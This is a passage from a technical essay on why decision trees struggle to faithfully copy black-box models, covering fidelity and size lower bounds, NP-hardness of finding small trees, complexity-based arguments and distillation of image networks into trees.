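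Take a black box with two features between 0 and 1 that outputs yes when x1 is greater than x2. Its boundary is the diagonal of a square, and an axis-aligned tree needs a staircase here, as it did for the lender's debt rule. With k vertical strips of equal width and one threshold on x2 in the middle of each, the tree has 2k leaves. In every strip, the tree is wrong on two small triangles with sides of 1/(2k). Each triangle has an area of 1/(8k²), so the total error over k strips is

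k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

If inputs are spread evenly over the square, a tree needs 25 strips and 50 leaves to reach an error of 1%, and 500 leaves to reach 0.1%, while a single oblique test makes no errors.

With more features the number of leaves explodes. Suppose a black box outputs the sum of s independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every leaf covers a box in the feature space and holds one number, so the box must be narrow in all s directions or the sum will vary too much inside it. If every box has width w, the tree misses a share w² of the variance and needs w^(−s) leaves. Boxes of unequal size or shape do no better. For a given R²,

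leaves ≥ (1 / (1 − R²))^(s/2).

To reproduce 90% of the sum's variance, a tree needs at least 10 leaves for two features, 100,000 for ten and 10 billion for twenty. A person can write the sum in one line. Trees with a formula in each leaf, such as those SLIM grows, need only one leaf here.

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, found a corresponding problem with the amount of training data trees need. They study outcomes that are a sum of smooth functions of single features, plus noise. For axis-aligned trees with a constant in each leaf, the expected squared error falls no faster than m^(−2/(s+2)), where m is the number of examples and s is the number of features that matter. Halving this bound takes 64 times as much data with ten such features and 2,048 times as much with twenty. For methods designed for sums, the number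 of examples needed grows only about as fast as s^1.5.

The bound holds even if somebody who knows the true function chooses the partition, so it does not depend on greedy growth. Tan and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to each leaf's output using only the examples inside that leaf. Examples in other leaves may also show how income affects the outcome, but the tree cannot use them to set that leaf's output. In their simulations with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered, the error of CART trees fell at nearly the predicted rates. Random forests improved faster, but a forest is harder to read than a single tree.

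Copying a black box avoids part of this difficulty. The black box can label as many inputs as needed, and if it is deterministic, there is no noise to average out. But more queries do not reduce the number of boxes needed, and the bound of 100,000 leaves for ten features already assumes unlimited noiseless data.

The yes/no counterpart of a sum is a majority rule, which outputs yes when more than half of the features are yes. With 21 features, a leaf can be right on all its inputs only once 11 of the tested features agree, because until then the untested ones could still change the result. A tree that reproduces the rule exactly therefore needs at least 705,432 leaves in any test order, about a third of the number of rows in the full table.

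In *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time*, O'Donnell and Servedio prove a general inequality that covers other rules of this kind. It applies to monotone functions, where changing a feature from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no. A function's average sensitivity is the number of features that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For a monotone function, this number is at most the square root of log₂ L, where L is the number of leaves in a tree that computes the function. For a majority of 21 features, the average sensitivity is 3.7, so L is at least 2^13.7, or about 13,000. Counting directly gives a much larger lower bound, but the inequality also works for weighted scores, where there is no easy way to count.

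A surrogate does not have to be exact, but the proof of the same inequality also gives a lower bound on the size of a tree with 90% fidelity. Let yes be +1 and no be −1, and let an input's tally be the sum of its features. For any tree with L leaves, the average of output times tally is at most the square root of log₂ L. For the majority rule, this average is about 0.80√n. A tree that disagrees with the rule on 10% of inputs can lower it by at most 0.41√n, even if all the disagreements fall on the most lopsided inputs. At least 0.385√n remains, so the tree has at least about 2^(0.15n) leaves, which is more than 30,000 for 101 features.

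Unordered if-then rules do better than trees here, but they also become unmanageable. Amano (2009) proves in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* that the number of rules needed to match the majority rule at any fixed fidelity below 100% grows exponentially in √n. For trees, the exponent grows in proportion to n.

Which functions require large trees depends on the tests a tree may use. *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (2018) deals with trees that can test whether the number of yes features in any chosen group is odd. Such a tree computes parity with one test, but for the majority rule it still needs a path with at least (n − 1)/2 tests. Small trees with oblique tests can compute both functions, but a similar counting argument shows that they cannot compute most functions.

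### When inputs keep away from the boundary

The tree for the diagonal made errors only near the boundary, so its fidelity depends on how many inputs lie there. Moshkovitz and colleagues construct the worst case by placing groups of four points at regular intervals along a slanted line. In each group, two points lie just above the line and have one output, and two lie just below it and have the other. An axis-aligned test can split only the groups next to its cut. Nearly every group therefore reaches a leaf whole, and the leaf classifies two of its four points correctly.

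A tree with L leaves classifies at most m/2 + 4L of the m points correctly, so a tree with 50 leaves is less than 51% accurate once there are more than 20,000 points. When the inputs were evenly spread, 50 leaves were enough for 99% accuracy. The boundary is equally simple in both cases, and a single oblique test classifies every point correctly.

If no input lies close to the decision boundary, there is an upper limit on how deep a tree must be to reproduce the model's outputs on those inputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues scale all features to lie between −1 and 1, and call data r-separated if any two examples with different outputs differ by at least 2r in some feature. A tree that compares every feature with a fixed grid of thresholds then separates all such pairs. Its depth is at most 6n/r for n features, regardless of the number of examples.

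This bound is too loose to guarantee a readable tree. With ten features and r = 0.05, it allows a depth of 1,200. For yes/no features written as −1 and 1, r is 1 and the bound is 6n, which is worse than the obvious limit of n. Separation alone could not give a much better result, because the inputs of parity are as far apart as yes/no features allow and parity still needs exponentially many leaves.

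Under a stronger condition, the bound no longer depends on the number of features. Suppose some set of weights, with absolute values adding up to 1, puts every example's weighted sum at least γ away from zero on the correct side. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that some test on a single feature is then right on a share of examples close to 1/2 + γ/2 or higher. With yes/no features, those that point to the correct output carry at least (1 + γ)/2 of the weight in every example. The weighted average of the features' accuracies is therefore at least (1 + γ)/2, so at least one feature must be that accurate.

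The same holds if some examples count more than others, so a greedy program can find a useful test at every node. An earlier result by Kearns and Mansour on greedy tree growth then implies that the tree needs at most (1/ε)^(O(1/γ²)) leaves to reach an error of ε, where γ is the margin. If the constant hidden by the O were 1, a generous margin of 1/3 and an error of 10% would allow a billion leaves. For a majority vote of n features, the margin is only 1/n, because a single feature can decide the result. The exponent is then of order n², which makes the bound far larger than the full table of 2^n outputs.

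Real data have small margins but often allow trees of moderate size. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 13 data sets and removed up to 35% of the points to make each one linearly separable. The resulting margins ranged from 0.33 down to 0.000002. Ordinary trees trained on the original data still averaged between 11 and 414 tests, with accuracies from 67% to 100%, so the bound is much too pessimistic for these tasks. However, these trees predicted true outcomes rather than a model's outputs, and a black box trained on the same data may have a more intricate boundary than the outcomes require.

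The tree with 414 tests was 83% accurate on the Adult data set. A score that counts how many of about six conditions a person meets, with a cut-off for the total, was 81% accurate. Such a score is an oblique test on a few yes/no conditions, and it stays short when an axis-aligned tree has to list every combination of those conditions.

### Three possibilities for shallow trees

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a shallow tree can approximate a black box for every distribution of inputs. The black box has yes/no outputs, and the tree can use only a given set of tests. The black box is approximable by these tests if, for every distribution of inputs and every error above zero, some finite tree built from the tests has at most that error. This tree can be as deep as necessary.

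The black box is interpretable by the tests, in the technical sense, if there is a single function f such that, for every distribution, a tree of depth f(ε) can achieve an error of ε once ε is small enough for that distribution. If the same f works for every distribution and every ε, the black box is uniformly interpretable.

For example, a black box might output yes for points inside a ball of radius 1, which in two dimensions is a disc.

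- If the tree may only test the horizontal coordinate, the disc is not approximable. The centre and a point directly above the disc have the same horizontal coordinate, so a distribution that puts half of the inputs on each keeps the fidelity at 50%.
- If the tree may use any oblique test, the disc is approximable but not interpretable. Straight cuts can follow the circle as closely as one likes, but the more the inputs crowd around it, the more cuts the tree needs, and there is no upper limit.
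- If the tree may use any oblique test and no inputs fall in a ring just outside the circle, the disc is uniformly interpretable. A polygon that fits inside the ring separates the two outputs perfectly for every distribution. For a ring between radius 1 and 1.1, an octagon is enough. For a ring ten times narrower, a polygon with 23 sides is enough.

Bressan and colleagues prove that every black box is either not approximable, approximable but not interpretable, or uniformly interpretable at a constant depth. The theorem requires the set of tests to have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is finite for both axis-aligned and oblique tests on a fixed number of features. The constant depth depends on the black box and the tests, but not on the distribution or the required fidelity. The theorem rules out black boxes that need slightly deeper trees as the required fidelity rises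 from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, without ever reaching a depth limit that holds for all distributions.

The proof depends on whether shallow trees can always do slightly better than guessing. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth at most d beats a coin toss by a fixed amount. Von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory then gives a weighted collection of such trees in which the correct trees outweigh the incorrect ones on every input in a finite sample. A fixed number r of trees drawn from the collection still has a correct majority on each of those inputs. These r trees can be combined into one by attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf outputs the majority vote, and the combined tree has depth at most r × d. If the sample is large enough, this tree also does well on the whole distribution.

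If no such d exists, then for each depth there is a distribution on which every tree of that depth fails, and for any proposed function f, a suitable mixture of these distributions rules it out. The points along the slanted line provide such distributions, because for every number of leaves, some data set drawn from them leaves every axis-aligned tree of that size doing little better than guessing. A diagonal boundary is therefore approximable but not interpretable by axis-aligned tests.

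That classification is often less serious in practice than it sounds, because the definitions cover every possible input distribution and a lender deals with only one. When inputs were evenly spread, a tree with 50 leaves copied the diagonal with 99% fidelity.

Uniform interpretability also does not ensure a readable tree. If the proof needs 50 trees of depth 4, the combined tree can have a depth of 200. The ball with a gap shows that a large tree can be unavoidable. Each leaf that outputs no is a region with flat sides that does not touch the ball, so it can cover only a small cap of the sphere at the gap's outer edge. With 20 features and a 10% gap, each cap contains less than a hundred-millionth of that sphere, so any oblique tree that is right everywhere needs over 100 million leaves.

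On n yes/no features, the classification does not separate easy functions from hard ones. A tree that tests one feature at a time never needs a depth greater than n, so every function is uniformly interpretable, including parity. For 20 features, the constant that bounds the depth is at most 20, yet a tree for parity has about a million leaves. A limit on depth therefore helps explain only single decisions. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, assume that many models have no surrogate tree of manageable size, and they follow single paths through a surrogate tree without building it. Bressan and colleagues do not address how much computation or how many queries it takes to find a good tree.

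### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

The results above depend on the form of the explanation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for a limit that applies to every form. Rao measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao then proves that an explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must differ from the model on at least one input (the complexity gap theorem). If the explanation matched the model on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer.

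The theorem is correct, but it guarantees very little, only that the explanation differs from the model on at least one input. With 20 yes/no features, an explanation that is wrong on one input has a fidelity of 99.9999%. Suppose a lender's model follows a four-leaf tree except for 1,000 applicants whose outputs somebody entered by hand. Any program for the full model has to store those exceptions, so the tree is much simpler than the model. If there are ten million possible applicants, all equally likely, the tree still has a fidelity of 99.99%. Rao also derives a lower bound on the largest error on any one input. For yes/no outputs, this bound implies only that at least one output is wrong.

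The theorem also cannot explain why trees fail on parity. Parity has very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can compute it for any number of features. A neural network with a million weights that computes parity has the same low complexity, because the measure depends on the function, not on how the network stores it. The size of a network therefore does not prove that every short explanation of it is wrong. There is also no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so the gap in complexity between a particular network and a proposed explanation is usually unknown.

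Rao treats program length as a stand-in for the mental effort of understanding a function. This works well for parity, but a cipher can also have a short program, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Conversely, a tree with 50 leaves is a long description of a diagonal boundary, but some readers may follow it more easily than an equation.

Rao explains a smooth function by dividing the feature space into a grid and recording one output per cell, so the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. He considers this growth intrinsic to explaining smooth functions, but it is intrinsic only for some of them. A sum of features is also smooth, and it can be described in one line. The exponential growth in that case comes from holding the output constant within each cell, as it did for the trees above.

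In the same paper, Rao makes the stronger argument that for almost every function of n yes/no features, any explanation noticeably shorter than the full table of 2^n outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof compares the number of short explanations with the chance that a given one matches a random function on three-quarters of its inputs. This comparison works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, although the theorem claims the result for nearly the whole length. Even with this limit, for almost all functions of 20 features, no axis-aligned tree with fewer than about 25,000 leaves has a fidelity above 75%.

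However, a neural network with many features cannot be a typical random function. With 40 yes/no features, the full table has about 1.1 trillion entries. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, less than 2% of the table's length. Its function therefore has a much shorter description than a typical random function, although that description may be the network itself.

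## Why a small tree can be hard to find even when it exists

Even if a neural network computes exactly the same function as some tree with 50 leaves, there may be no fast way to find that tree. With 100 yes/no features, there are more than 10^100 trees of that size. An extraction program cannot check them all, so it has to choose tests by some rule, which can make it miss the right tree.

In learning theory's version of this search, the learner can query an unknown function f on any input, and it also receives random inputs from a distribution D with their outputs. The task assumes that some tree with s leaves computes f. With high probability, the learner must output a tree that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, point out that this also describes converting an accurate but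 inscrutable model into a readable one. TREPAN works under the same conditions, but without a guarantee that a small tree exists.

For n yes/no features, the learner needs only a number of examples proportional to s log n, because a tree with s leaves that fits that many examples probably matches f on most other inputs too. The hard part is computing a tree that fits them.

### A vertex cover hidden in a function

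Koch and colleagues prove that finding the smallest possible tree is NP-hard, even with queries. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including thousands that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Because the proof allows randomness, it shows more precisely that a fast algorithm for finding the smallest tree would yield fast randomised algorithms for all these problems.

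The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of vertices that includes at least one endpoint of every edge in a graph. For a graph with n vertices, Koch and colleagues define an edge-indicator function with one yes/no feature per vertex. It outputs yes only if exactly two features are yes and an edge connects the corresponding vertices. Three graphs on the vertices A, B, C and D show how the size of the decision tree relates to the size of the cover.

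| Graph | Edges | Smallest vertex cover | Leaves in the smallest tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | AB, AC, AD | 1 (A) | 8 |
| Path | AB, BC, CD | 2 (B and C) | 9 |
| Triangle and a separate vertex | AB, BC, AC | 2 (A and B) | 8 |

The input in which every feature is no follows one path through the tree, and the vertices tested on that path must form a vertex cover. If they missed both endpoints of some edge, the input with yes only at those two endpoints would follow the same path to the same leaf, although its output should be yes. So if the graph needs a large cover, the path must be long.

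The triangle shows that tree size tracks cover size only loosely. It needs a larger cover than the star, but its tree is no larger. In general, a graph with n vertices, m edges and a cover of size k has a tree with at most k + m + mn leaves. If a graph needs a cover of size k′, every tree for it has at least k′ + m leaves. Suppose we want to know whether a graph with 100 vertices and 150 edges has a cover of 60 or needs at least 66. If it has a cover of 60, its smallest tree has at most 15,210 leaves, and if it needs at least 66, its smallest tree has at least 216. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't let us reliably distinguish the two cases by the size of the tree.

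Koch and colleagues close the gap by adding ℓ further blocks of n features. The bounds become

at most (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn leaves, or at least (ℓ + 1)(k′ + m) leaves.

The padding multiplies every term except mn. With ℓ + 1 = 5,000, the graph with a cover of 60 has a tree with at most 1,065,000 leaves, while a graph that needs 66 has no tree with fewer than 1,080,000. An algorithm that always finds the smallest tree would tell these cases apart, which is NP-hard for some fixed percentage gap between the cover sizes.

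Answering a learner's queries about this function requires only looking at the list of edges. Earlier proofs lacked this property because the function itself contained the solution to a hard problem. For example, f might output yes whenever at least one feature from a secret set is yes. Random examples may not reveal the set, but a learner with queries can find it by switching on one feature at a time.

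A surrogate only has to match f on most inputs, so the proof also needs a distribution of inputs under which every small tree makes many errors. Koch and colleagues identify a small set of inputs for which any tree that matches f on just that set must be large. They then extend the argument to learners that may err on a constant fraction of inputs.

The result holds even if the learner has a complete description of f and D, so the difficulty does not come from limited access to the model. It also holds if f is itself a decision tree that is larger than necessary. Deciding whether a small tree exists is also hard, so when an extraction method fails to find one, there may be no quick way to tell whether a better method would have succeeded.

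### Trees close to the smallest

In the worst case, finding a small tree remains hard even if the reader will accept 20 leaves where 10 would suffice. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that, for every constant C, finding a tree with at most C times the smallest number of leaves is still NP-hard when the tree may err on some constant share ε of inputs.

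The 2024 proof starts with a small gap, say between s leaves and 1.01 × s, and widens it with XOR. It combines r copies of the function, each with its own features, into a new function that outputs yes when an odd number of the copies output yes. A tree for the new function can handle the copies one after another, with a tree for the second copy attached to every leaf of the first, and so on, which takes s^r leaves. If no tree can do much better, the gap grows from 1% to a factor of 1.01^r, which reaches two with 70 copies.

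Most of the proof shows that no tree saves many leaves by treating the copies jointly. Earlier results of this type guaranteed only that r copies need at least (s′)^(cr) leaves, where s′ is the number that one copy needs and c is a constant below 1. With s′ = 1,000 and c = 0.99, the bound loses about 7% per copy, more than the 1% that each copy contributes. Koch and colleagues therefore had to prove a version with no loss in the exponent.

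The trees in this proof are far too large to read. If one copy needs 1,000 leaves, 70 copies need about 10^210. Theorists still count this size as polynomial, because the number of copies stays fixed while the graph grows. The theorem describes how search time grows with the size of the problem, so it does not show that finding a 10-leaf tree on 30 features is slow.

### What the known algorithms guarantee

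The best known method for finding the smallest tree uses dynamic programming and takes time 2^(O(n)), where n is the number of features. For 100 features, 2^100 is about 10^30 steps. In 1989 Ehrenfeucht and Haussler found a much faster algorithm, though it may return a larger tree. It learns from random examples under any distribution in time n^(O(log s)), where s is the size of the smallest tree.

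Their algorithm uses the fact that at every test in a tree, one of the two branches has at most half of the remaining leaves. A path through a tree with s leaves can therefore enter the smaller branch at most log₂ s times, so the algorithm starts with a limit of log₂ s such moves. For each feature and each answer, it checks whether it can fit the examples on that side with the limit reduced by one. When it can, it keeps the test and continues on the other side with the same limit. It never has to revise the choice, because a tree that fits all the examples also fits any subset of them.

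Suppose the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and there are 100 features. A function with a 16-leaf tree takes 100^4, or 100 million, steps, which is a tenth of a second at a billion steps per second. A function with a 1,000-leaf tree takes about 10^20 steps, or 3,000 years. The exponent depends only on the number of leaves, so for any fixed cap on that number, the time is polynomial in the number of features.

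The algorithm's weakness is the size of the tree it returns. On 100 features, a tree within a budget of four moves can have about four million leaves, so the algorithm may return an unreadable tree for a function that 16 leaves could express. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler listed producing smaller trees as an open problem, and by 2024 nobody had made progress on it.

Queries help when all inputs are equally likely. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a query algorithm for this case that runs in time n^(O(log log n)). It relies on a feature's influence, the share of inputs on which flipping that feature changes the output. A learner with queries can estimate influence by flipping the feature and comparing outputs. Blanc and colleagues prove that any tree can be pruned, with little loss of accuracy, so that each remaining node tests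 a feature that is influential there. The search then needs to consider only a few features at each node.

The algorithm also works when f is only close to a small tree, as is usual with a trained model, but its running time depends on the permitted error. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives the full running time as poly(n) × (s/ε)^(O(log((log s)/ε))). For 1,000 leaves and an error of 10%, taking the hidden constant to be 1, the second factor is more than 10^26. The algorithm improves the rate at which running time grows, but its guarantee doesn't make extraction practical at that size.

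*Open Problem* (2022) asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists when all inputs are equally likely. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) observes that the algorithms with such guarantees differ greatly from the greedy programs people use, so their running times do little to explain why greedy trees often work.

### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Researchers have proved stronger lower bounds for learners that see only random examples. Several of these bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns the problem 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n yes/no variables, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. According to ETH, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

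AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input, and a computer has checked the proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), times a polynomial. If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 967,000 instead of 1,000,000. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that this algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The refutation therefore changes what theorists can prove, but it does not make the search for a small tree faster in practice.

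The bounds that lost their support include the main results of *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022). The paper showed under a randomised form of ETH that learning trees with s = n leaves takes time at least roughly n^(log log s) if the learner may err on at most 1/n of inputs. It also derived a bound of n^(Ω(log s)), which matches Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm, from a conjecture that even rough solutions to the set cover problem are hard to find. The refutation does not disprove that conjecture, but some of the evidence for it depended on ETH.

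In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, instead of relying on ETH. LWE is the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations that share a secret solution from random ones, and much of modern cryptography depends on its difficulty.

| Result | Learner's access | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
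| No fast algorithm finds the smallest tree (Koch and colleagues, 2023) | queries and examples | not all of NP has fast randomised algorithms | stands |
| The same for trees within any constant factor of the smallest (Koch and colleagues, 2024) | queries and examples | the same | stands |
| The same for trees within a factor of 2^((log s)^γ), for any γ < 1 (Koch and colleagues, 2024) | queries and examples | SAT has no randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithm | stands |
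| Time of at least roughly n^(log log s) (Koch and colleagues, 2022) | examples | randomised ETH | support lost |
| Time n^(Ω(log s)) (Koch and colleagues, 2022) | examples | set cover conjecture | conjecture open, with less evidence |
| No algorithm in time n^(o(log n / (log log n)²)) for trees with n leaves (Vardi) | examples | LWE takes exponential time | stands |

The new algorithm does not affect the assumption in the third row, which also concerns the running time of SAT algorithms, because it is far slower than quasipolynomial time. Quasipolynomial time means 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. With c = 2 and a million variables, the exponent is about 400, compared with 967,000 for the new algorithm. Fortnow notes that the new result is not close even to 2^(n^o(1)), which would still be slower than quasipolynomial time.

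In 2009 Alekhnovich and colleagues proved a bound that rules out polynomial-time learning from examples. This bound is harder to classify because Koch and colleagues have described its assumption in two ways. In 2022 they described it as the absence of randomised subexponential algorithms for SAT, and in 2024 as ETH. If "subexponential" in the 2022 description means 2^(n^ε) for every ε above zero, the new algorithms do not contradict that assumption.

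Koch and colleagues concluded in 2023 that even a subexponential algorithm for finding the smallest tree was unlikely, because it would solve SAT too quickly. That claim now needs weaker wording. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues propose that theorists instead rely on a hypothesis Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990, which is consistent with the new algorithms. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above zero. The 2023 reduction turns a SAT instance of size n into a tree problem with about n² features, so under the randomised form of Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis, finding the smallest tree on N features still takes more than 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) steps. Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH does not make the statements derived from it false, so the bound of n^(log log s) may be true, but it needs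 a new proof.

Vardi's bound applies to learners that cannot make queries, whatever form their output takes. Bshouty showed in 1993 that a learner with queries can learn any function that a small tree computes in polynomial time, if the output may be a formula with three layers of ANDs and ORs. Someone with query access can therefore obtain an accurate copy quickly, but it is hard to obtain that copy as a small tree.

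### Whether trained models are hard cases

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm that succeeds on every function, but it does not show how often trained models are among the hard functions. The edge-indicator function of a graph with 100 vertices and 150 edges outputs yes on 150 of about 10^30 inputs. If all inputs were equally likely, a single leaf that always outputs no would match it almost perfectly. The function becomes hard only under a distribution concentrated on those 150 inputs and others that differ from them in one feature. A lender's applicants are unlikely to be distributed that way.

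Optimisation software also solves many NP-hard problems of realistic size. Vidal and Ferry cite experiments in which better algorithms and hardware together made general-purpose solvers for integer programs between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s onwards. The optimal-tree solvers from the section on extraction come from this line of work, and they can often find a tree with three or four levels and prove it optimal.

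These points give reason for hope, but they do not show that small trees are easy to find for trained models. Showing that would require a property that trained models have and that makes the search fast. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proposes one for neural networks.

He considers a network that computes the same function as a tree with s leaves and depth r, and uses its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each input. Each node of the tree corresponds to a partial rule, such as "fewer than three late payments and income below 3,000" in the lending tree. The network has the linear representation property for this tree if, for every node, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 on inputs that reach the node and 0 on all others. The weights must also stay below a fixed size τ.

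The property lets a program check a partial path before building the rest of the tree. If no weighted sum of the activations reproduces a partial rule, the rule cannot be a step in the tree, and the program can drop every tree that contains it. With query access alone, the program cannot make this check and may not notice a wrong first test until the tree is finished.

Boix-Adserà proves that when all combinations of yes/no features are equally likely, one can extract a tree with s leaves in time polynomial in s, the number of features, the number of activations, their size and τ. For other distributions, the time is polynomial in 2^r instead of s, where r is the tree's depth. This makes little difference for a balanced tree, which has about 2^r leaves, but a tree with 20 leaves can have a depth of 19, in which case 2^r is 524,288.

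This is consistent with the NP-hardness results, which hold even for a learner that can inspect the function, so access to the internals is not enough by itself. The activations help only if they encode the steps of a small tree, and a network could compute the same function another way.

Boix-Adserà implemented the algorithm and used it to extract trees from deep networks. He had trained these networks to reproduce decision trees, so a small tree existed for each one. The experiments show that networks can learn to encode a tree's steps linearly when a tree generated the data, but not how often networks trained on medical or financial records do so. He cites many studies that found high-level features encoded linearly in networks, but encoding a few such features linearly is a much weaker condition than encoding every step of a particular tree that way. He also expects that other simple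 types of model may be better than trees at capturing what networks compute.

### Converting a forest into one tree

For a random forest, the internals are already trees, and extraction can be exact, as with Vidal and Schiffer's born-again trees, which match the forest on every input. Their algorithm works on boxes made up of neighbouring cells of the grid that the forest's thresholds create. If the forest's output is constant on a box, one leaf is enough. Otherwise, the smallest tree for the box is given by

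leaves(box) = the minimum, over all tests that split the box, of leaves(one part) + leaves(other part).

Like many optimal-tree solvers, the algorithm stores these results to avoid recomputing them. Even so, five features with nine thresholds each create 100,000 cells and about 503 million boxes. Each additional feature with nine thresholds multiplies the number of boxes by 55.

Vidal and Schiffer proved that finding the smallest decision tree equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard. The reason is that a 3-SAT instance can be written as a forest. For each of the instance's m conditions, the forest contains a tree with at most four leaves that outputs yes if the condition holds. It also contains m − 1 trees that always output no, so a majority of the 2m − 1 trees outputs yes only when all m conditions hold. If no assignment satisfies them all, the forest always outputs no, and the smallest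 equivalent tree is a single leaf. A fast method for finding the smallest tree would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This example is difficult because the tree must agree with the model exactly. If only one assignment satisfies all the conditions, a one-leaf tree that always outputs "no" is wrong on a single input, and any extraction program would find this tree immediately. The hard part is proving that no exception exists. Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm uses bounds to skip most boxes, and found optimal trees for forests trained on several real data sets.

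## Images, games and control tasks: how the choice of tests limits the tree

A random forest already contains tests, so Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm only has to rearrange them. A network that classifies photographs or steers a robot contains none, so whoever extracts a tree from it must first choose what the tests can check. That choice limits the tree, which can only combine the tests it is given. The choice is easy for loan applications, because readers already understand income and late payments. It is harder for photographs, because the network receives each one as thousands of brightness values, none of which means anything alone.

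### Tests on one pixel and tests on the whole image

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of small images, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A test on a single pixel checks for ink at one spot, and the result can change if the same digit sits three pixels further left. The tree therefore needs separate branches for different positions, slants and pen widths, and a reader who follows a path through it learns only that certain pixels were dark or light.

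Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, trained such trees to copy a network that was 99.25% accurate. The trees predicted the ten scores the network computes before it picks a digit, which carry more information than the digit alone. With at most ten tests on a path, the copy was 86.55% accurate, so it must disagree with the network on at least 12.7% of images. Removing the depth limit raised accuracy only to 88.28%. Liu and colleagues consider trees deeper than ten levels extremely hard for people to understand.

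Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, had already tried richer tests. Each node of their soft decision tree holds a filter, which is a set of 784 weights covering the whole image. The node sends an image x to the right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·x + b))),

where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels, b is a constant, and β sets how sharp the decision is. If β(w·x + b) equals 2, the image goes right with a probability of 88% and left with 12%. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its leaf, and each leaf holds a fixed probability for every digit. Because these numbers change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust all the filters together instead of choosing them greedily from the root down. A penalty encourages each node to use both of its branches, since training otherwise got stuck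 with nodes that sent almost every image the same way.

The tree takes its answer from the most probable leaf. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining the average would require every filter in the tree.

| Model | Input to each test | Training target | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, depth 10 | one pixel | true labels | 84.50% |
| Ordinary tree, depth 10 | one pixel | network's scores | 86.55% |
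| Soft tree, depth 8 | all 784 pixels | true labels | 94.45% |
| Soft tree, depth 8 | all 784 pixels | true labels and network's outputs | 96.76% |
| Network copied by the soft tree | – | true labels | 99.21% |

Replacing pixel tests with filters raised accuracy by about ten points, while training the tree to copy the network raised it by about two. On MNIST, copying closed about half of the gap between the soft tree and the network. On a data set of printed letters, it closed only about a sixth of the gap, raising a soft tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, compared with 95.9% for the networks it copied.

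The drawback of the filters is that a single path through the MNIST tree now involves eight of them, or 6,272 weights. Frosst and Hinton could still interpret some filters by viewing them as pictures. One that separates 3s from 8s responds to ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the board game Connect Four, the root filter separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. These filters can be interpreted because the digits and the board always occupy the same part of the input. In a photograph the object can be anywhere, so a fixed filter over raw pixels has much the same weakness as a single pixel.

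### Trees that test a network's own features

Later trees for photographs test features computed by a neural network rather than raw pixels. *NBDT* (Neural-Backed Decision Trees, 2020) reports that such trees either matched the leading networks of the time to within 0.15% or beat them by more than 1% on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, four standard collections of photographs.

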